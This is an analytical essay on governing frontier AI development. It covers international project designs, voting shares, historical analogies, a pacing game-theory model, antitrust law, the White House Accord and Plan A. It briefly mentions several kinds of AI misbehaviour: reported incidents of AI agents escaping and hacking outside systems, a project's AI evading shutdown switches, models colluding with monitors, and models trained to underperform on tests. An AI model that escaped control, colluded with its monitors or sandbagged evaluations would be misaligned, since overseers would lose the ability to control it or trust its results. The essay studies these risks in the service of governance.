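A third design, multi-sovereign deterrence, combines a shared project with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed. One international body would gather most frontier compute at a few sites far from cities. Member states would keep the means to stop the project, including remote off-switches that about 30% of members could trigger together. As a last resort, a country could bomb the sites.

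| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries | Nine founders; others can buy in | Open to all willing countries |
| Votes | No rule | In proportion to shares; the US has 52% | A strong executive at first; a large minority can order a pause |
| Model weights | Inside the sealed facility | Encrypted and split among the founders | At the body's own sites |
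| Outside developers | No training above 10²⁴ calculations | Training above 10²⁷ needs approval | Research above a set limit moves to the shared sites |
| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Profits follow investment, with 10% of shares reserved for all cooperating countries | Shared technology, and computing quotas that reflect population and need |

### Who could outvote whom

MacAskill's draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for countries that neither attack members nor train large models without permission. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, and major ones need two-thirds. The major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits its model spec must contain, and when to deploy a model or release its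 weights.

MacAskill's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision, but the treaty text omits this. The table shows both versions and assumes that the eight other founders have equal shares, governments have bought everything on sale and every share carries a vote.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, treaty text | Major decision, with the founders' rule |
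|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The US and seven other founders | 65.1% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The US and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The US and every country outside the founding group | 85% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The United States can make ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it dislikes. It is supposed to need other members' votes for major decisions, but the draft treaty could let it make those alone too. Companies can own shares but cannot vote, and the draft does not explain how to count unsold shares. If only shares with votes count, then before any of the 23% of shares for sale are bought, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone. The same would be true if companies bought the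 whole 23%.

The founders' rule would prevent this. The United States would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders, so any four of them could block a major decision with only 7.5% of the shares. Allies negotiating such a treaty should care more about this rule than about a few extra percentage points of votes.

### Compared with an American project or regulated companies

MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the feasible alternatives, though he is not confident about it.

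| Compared with | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; possibly a larger lead, and so more room to pause | Bureaucracy could cause delay or mistakes that lead to an AI takeover; more participants make secrets harder to keep |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing and more time to deal with misalignment; possibly better security | Power is more concentrated and easier to abuse; less innovation |

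MacAskill's preference is in tension with Davidson and Hadshar's guess that a single Western project would do more harm than good. Whether the two views are compatible depends largely on how well the allies' votes would restrain the United States. MacAskill has also become more doubtful, explaining in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he now thinks a software-only takeoff could be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken the first reason.

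MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would keep it well ahead of competitors and make companies want to take part. It would also bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop. This is a bad trade if the members then fail to stop.

Belfield proposes building up more gradually. The United States and its allies would run a pilot with private companies, increase their investment if it went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Members could also learn from the pilot before giving up their alternatives. But Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades to build.

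### How Intelsat shared power

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

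Votes depended on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes, which it could not reach without some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

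Intelsat's satellites covered the globe by 1969. In 1973 the United States, which had earlier accepted limits on its power, gave up its majority under a permanent agreement that capped its share of votes at 40%. Intelsat also began taking over management that year from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

The United States was willing to be generous partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. An AGI project could instead widen that lead. MacAskill's treaty is also temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might be much stronger than its partners and have little reason to give anything up. A satellite network also could not have overpowered the countries that shared it.

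American allies do have more to bargain with this time. For example, AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the other founders could threaten to withhold supplies. They might also threaten to build their own AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes a case for a joint project without the United States or China, and counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in other countries. The threat of a rival project could help to create a shared one, but carrying it out would add another developer to the race.

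### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Unlike Intelsat, the Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union to join. Bernard Baruch presented this American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005). Under the plan, which was much the same idea as MAGIC but for nuclear weapons, an international organisation would control the raw materials for the weapons and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

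Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its own weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that found the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, talks dragged on until the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body the plan had proposed.

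Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) draws lessons for later technologies from the period of the Baruch Plan. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes its finding that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". Passages from the study in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* add that such schemes become more realistic when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is already in crisis. People in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but there might not be so clear a warning about AI before it is too late for countries to agree.

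China could object to MacAskill's plan much as the Soviets objected to Baruch's, because it would have to stop training large models on its own and join a project in which the United States held 52% of the shares. It could refuse and keep its labs going. Those labs are months behind the American ones, whereas the Soviet Union took three years to catch up, while talks continued. A project among allies would avoid this negotiation, but the race with China would continue. To make that race less dangerous, MacAskill proposes offering cooperative non-members a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. China would have to trust the project to keep that promise after the project had become much stronger.

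Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial enforcement aimed at particular dangers. The two cases are only weak evidence, but they support the same conclusion, since allies managed to share a technology that threatened none of them while rivals failed to share one that did.

### Whether a committee could act in time

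International organisations are often slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, 11 years after its founding, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Even Intelsat's 60-day rule could be too slow for a fast takeoff. If capability doubled every month and work continued during those 60 days, the newest model would be four times as capable by the end.

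Delay is less dangerous if the project has to stop while its members argue. Under MacAskill's draft, a model stays unreleased until two-thirds of the votes approve it. But the draft does not list training a model, or using it inside the project, among the major decisions. Two-thirds must also approve a general policy on scaling up AI safely. Unless that policy required a pause, the United States could keep training more capable models while its allies debated whether to release the last one. A misaligned model could already be dangerous during training or internal use.

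A shared project would be safer if continuing required a large majority, so that a minority could stop it. Multi-sovereign deterrence comes close to this, since about 30% of its members could switch off the chips. But the same minority could threaten a shutdown to win unrelated concessions, and hackers might try to trigger one. For a training run, these risks are probably worth accepting.

Setting up the project also takes time. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law that began the process to a signed agreement, which was quick for a treaty but longer than Gan's entire 18-month takeoff. They moved that quickly by starting with a small group, letting the Europeans negotiate as a bloc and postponing the hardest questions. Forethought's series also includes an emergency plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month while countries drafted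 treaties. A month would be enough only if they had done most of the work beforehand.

### If the host country seized the data centres

Voting rules would not stop a country from seizing the data centres on its own territory. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's compute would be in the United States, so an American president could send troops into those data centres, expel the foreign staff and keep running the AI.

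MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to prevent this. The switches would have to work without American help, and the other founders would have to use them before the project's AI found a way around them. Those founders might hesitate, because a shutdown would destroy much of what they had paid for and could start a conflict with their most powerful ally.

MacAskill also thinks the United States might refuse the switches. The footnotes to *An international project to develop AGI* give a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips and broke the agreement, it would still have half the project's compute after everyone else destroyed theirs. In Gan's model, research would then continue at about 71% of its former pace. The United States would be slowed, but it would still control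 the project, and nobody else would have a comparable one.

The allies could also cut off supplies of chips and chip-making machines. That would hurt the United States if takeoff lasted years, but the chips already in its data centres might be enough for a takeoff of a few months.

A neutral host has less ability to exploit the project. If Singapore seized MAGIC's facility, it could not dominate the world's armies, at least without the AI's help. But it also could not defend the facility alone against a great power. Under multi-sovereign deterrence, other countries could bomb a site after its host seized it, though they might not dare if the host had nuclear weapons. The site's remote location would limit deaths from the bombing.

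These protections are imperfect, but a national project has nothing like them. A president who seized an American project would face only American courts, officials and soldiers. If the project were international, eight other governments would also have a reason to object and some physical means of resisting. The protections would be most useful before a seizure, because a plot is harder to prepare when foreign staff work in the same buildings and foreign governments receive the same reports.

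### How much say citizens would have

*Taking control* (2023) claims that MAGIC would allow "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Citizens would have this oversight only through their governments, and some would have very little. MacAskill's board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. If every country cooperated, India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would get about 0.9% from the reserved shares and have no seat unless it bought more. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would have nearly 1.9% if the smaller founders had equal shares.

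Forethought admits that the plan underrepresents most of humanity but thinks the United States would reject anything much fairer. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought says that moving from one ruler to a government representing a hundred million people matters more than moving from that to a government representing eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

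That is a reasonable argument against letting in governments that might help a dictator, but gradual disempowerment could also happen in a project made up entirely of democracies. Members would receive profits from AI in proportion to their investment. As those profits replaced income tax, governments would depend less on their citizens' work, a danger Drago and Laine warn about. The draft treaty doesn't require governments to pass the money on to their citizens.

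A shared project could reduce competition between countries, which a national project cannot end. Its members could agree not to sell AI for certain jobs, such as judging criminal cases, so that no member could gain an advantage by automating them first. Finance ministers might oppose such a rule, however, because automation would save money. Multi-sovereign deterrence would also monitor how its members use AI, so countries could check that none of them was secretly automating faster than agreed. But whoever ran the monitoring would see much of what the world's governments and companies were doing.

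## Slowing several labs together without merging them

A shared international project ends the race among its members by merging their work, while a common rule would keep the labs separate and limit how fast any of them could go. In Gan's model, a common rule makes three labs as safe as one, with a 6% risk of catastrophe, whereas restraint by only one lab leaves the risk at 57%. But Gan assumes that every lab obeys. Real labs would have to agree on a limit, and someone would have to catch and stop violators, which would give that enforcer power over all the labs.

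### A request from inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Fortune, 2026). Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

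The letter asked only for the ability to slow down. It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that development might have to slow to give society time to prepare.

### When firms hold back without a rule

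Two firms that fear a disaster may restrain each other without government involvement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how dangerous racing has to be before this is possible. In their model, firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms are "pacing" when they advance only as fast as safety research.

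Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows from its own progress at full speed, and β the rate at which a rival's progress at full speed shrinks it. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are. Lasting restraint is then possible only if that risk is at least:

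(1 − *g*)(α − β)

This is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Permanent racing remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds:

(1 − *g*)α

This is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing.

For example, let α be 30% a year, β be 24% and *g* be one half. Profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace.

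| Yearly risk from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | They race |
| 3% to 15% | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% | They can keep pacing, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from racing ahead by threatening to race forever in response. Better safety research makes restraint easier because firms gain less by racing. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1.2% and 6%.

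In another version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases an AI model. With a discount rate of 8% a year and a disaster risk of 4%, the formula allows restraint only if the delay is shorter than about 19 months. With a risk of 3.5%, the limit is about 10 months. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, including the discounting, the 19 months would shrink to about two. Above the 15% threshold, restraint is possible however long the delay.

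These results probably understate the problem of hidden progress, because in this version an AI model poses no danger until its release, whereas the OpenAI agents that escaped in July included unreleased models. Restraint has to start early, since a leader already far ahead of safety research may have too much to lose by waiting. The theoretical model also has only two firms, while a real lab that raced to punish one cheat would also be racing against labs that had kept their word.

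Distrust can also make a joint slowdown fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, stopping is irreversible and firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. They find that firms in this model always race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

### What antitrust law allows

The labs could sign a contract to slow down, but American antitrust law might forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Two labs that agreed not to train a better model would be withholding something their customers want.

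A safety motive might not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that an industry that wants an exemption on such grounds should ask Congress.

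Competitors are allowed to lobby together, so the employees' letter raises no antitrust problem. Competitors can usually share safety research and agree on how to test models, provided they don't use the standards to shut out rivals. An agreement on how capable AI may become, which Altman and Brockman proposed in November, is legally riskier because it directly limits the product.

A merger avoids this problem if the authorities allow it, because the merged labs no longer compete with each other. The law therefore gives labs that want to slow down together a reason to merge.

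Congress could remove the antitrust risk by exempting safety agreements or by setting the limit itself. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies some protection from antitrust claims, but it is unclear whether a slowdown would qualify. Any exemption should be narrow, allowing labs to discuss how fast to train models but not to discuss prices or divide up customers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

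### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for frontier developers to adopt four layers of control.

| Layer | What it does |
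|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checking team | Makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Oversees the other three, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems |

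The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

None of the four layers limits speed, so a lab could pass every audit and still race. The audits could have helped rivals restrain each other by revealing how advanced each lab's internal models were, but the findings go to the lab's own board. The controls also depend on executives taking warnings seriously. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

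### Pacing by thresholds

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed the employees' letter and found good evidence that AI is doing more of the work of AI research, but much less certainty about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. IFP therefore proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would offer it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, protection against AI-enabled attacks, or products for customers.

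Like Gan's common rule, this would move compute away from making models more capable. It would be much less strict, because IFP expects that even paced research could improve AI much faster than today. That makes it easier for labs to accept, but it might allow too much if the danger is as great as Gan assumes.

IFP wants near-term policies to meet five criteria. They should:

- focus on serious and irreversible harms
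- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

A regulator could be misused to entrench the few firms that already lead. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $200 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 40% for a challenger that earns $500 million. The rule could drive out the challenger and so consolidate the industry without a merger. This would be less likely if the rule applied only to the largest training runs and its costs rose with their size.

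Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and a data centre where inspectors could verify every use. It recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines on rapid AI progress. It also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy, to extend the American lead and gain time. Tighter controls might make China more willing to negotiate, since the side falling behind usually has more to gain from a deal, but they could also convince China that the United States wants dominance.

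### Plan A

The most detailed design for a common rule is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the United States and China agreed to delay it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the two countries could cooperate without trusting each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. They can trace existing chips through sales records and the high power use of data centres. AI Futures estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move their chips into data centres that the other side can inspect.

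Existing companies keep training and selling AI, but none may exceed a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level work on alignment inside secure data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Keeping several developers helps prevent a takeover because a model is less likely to collude with a monitor that another developer trained.

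Companies have to publish their research to prevent a monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights" (Axios, *First look*). Any company with enough chips could then build a comparable model. Outsiders could also search the published training records for signs of a secret loyalty.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the plan's forecasters expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading lab's compute by 2035. If the leader is one of the ten, the other nine would together have at least 2.25 times its compute. If all ten had models of similar quality, the leader could not overpower the other nine as long as they acted together.

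The plan doesn't go even more slowly because arms control treaties often collapse, and because chips and algorithms improve until someone could train a dangerous model on hardware that is easy to hide. A country could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, although AI Futures calculates that reaching superintelligence that way would take more than a decade. The forecasters roughly estimate a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and around a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then.

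### Objections to Plan A

Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, raises the more specific objection that the two governments have no procedure for settling disagreements. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese ones don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a bargain.

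Each country can back these threats by disabling the other's chips, if it accepts losing its own. The critique compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Dangerous AI research gives off no such signal, and experts disagree about what counts as dangerous. A country might also disable the chips for an unrelated reason, perhaps because its economy depended on them less than the other's did. One of the plan's authors replied that AI Futures would welcome a better procedure, and that even loosely structured bargaining with open research would be better than the current race.

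Others fear surveillance. Astral Codex Ten answers that the government already regulates makers of addictive medicines through similar registration and inspections, and that ordinary laptops and phones would need no licence. This is a good answer for chip factories, but data centres also process people's business plans and political strategies, and the critique warns that monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly all of this information. The plan lets some AI run without keeping records, but if the world used its full allowances, only about one chip in a million would be guaranteed to run this way.

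People with worse intentions could also misuse the plan's enforcement powers. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked who would set the ceiling and what would stop them from creating an artificial shortage for profit. The plan would ban new open-weight models (which anyone can download) after 2030 and rely on published research to keep power dispersed. Astral Codex Ten admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and drop the publication requirement. A commenter on the LessWrong critique thought governments would always prefer a version like that, because they would be choosing how much power to keep for themselves.

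The author replied that every other plan has the same weakness, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use. Those changes seem worth making. A government would have much of the power of a single project's director if it could see every lab's work, set the ceiling and switch off the chips, and had no duty to publish anything.

Publishing research is also risky. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter thought publishing it would be disastrous and wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also bring back the problem of sole access, since only cleared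 researchers and the two governments would know what the labs could do.

### What a rule needs that a merger doesn't

The director of a merged lab could simply order a slowdown, but separate labs need a common rule enforced from outside, starting with a limit that inspectors can measure.

| What the rule limits | How inspectors could measure it | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Count chips and check records of their use | Find better algorithms, or split the work into several runs |
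| Capability of the best model | Test it before the lab may go further | Hide the model, or train it to do badly on the tests |
| Share of compute for research | Monitor what the chips are doing | Disguise research as work for customers |
| Speed-up from automated research | Compare progress with and without AI | Choose the method that gives the lowest estimate |

Limits on compute are the easiest to check but become less effective as algorithms improve. Limits on capability target the danger more directly, though they depend on honest testing. Using both would make cheating harder. Plan A would also keep research and customer services in separate data centres, which would help inspectors tell them apart.

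Inspectors then need to verify what labs report. They could use security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, on-site staff and whistleblowers, so that a lab would have to get past several checks to cheat. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. If AI surpasses human researchers in 2027, as the November forecasts suggest, the first inspections would have to rely on chip counts, on-site staff and whistleblowers.

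Finally, someone has to stop a lab that breaks the rule. If cheating were worth $20 billion and inspectors would catch half of all cheats, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion to deter cheating. Cutting off a lab's chips would be quicker and more convincing, but it is also the power a government could most easily abuse to punish a lab it disliked, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. A law could reduce this danger by having one body set the limit, another inspect the labs, and a court approve any shutdown longer than a few days.

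Such an enforcer would still have less power than a single project. It could stop the labs from building a model, but it would not own their models or employ the people who know how to make them. A president who wanted to use AI for a coup would need a lab's help, and the other labs would have the means to expose the attempt.
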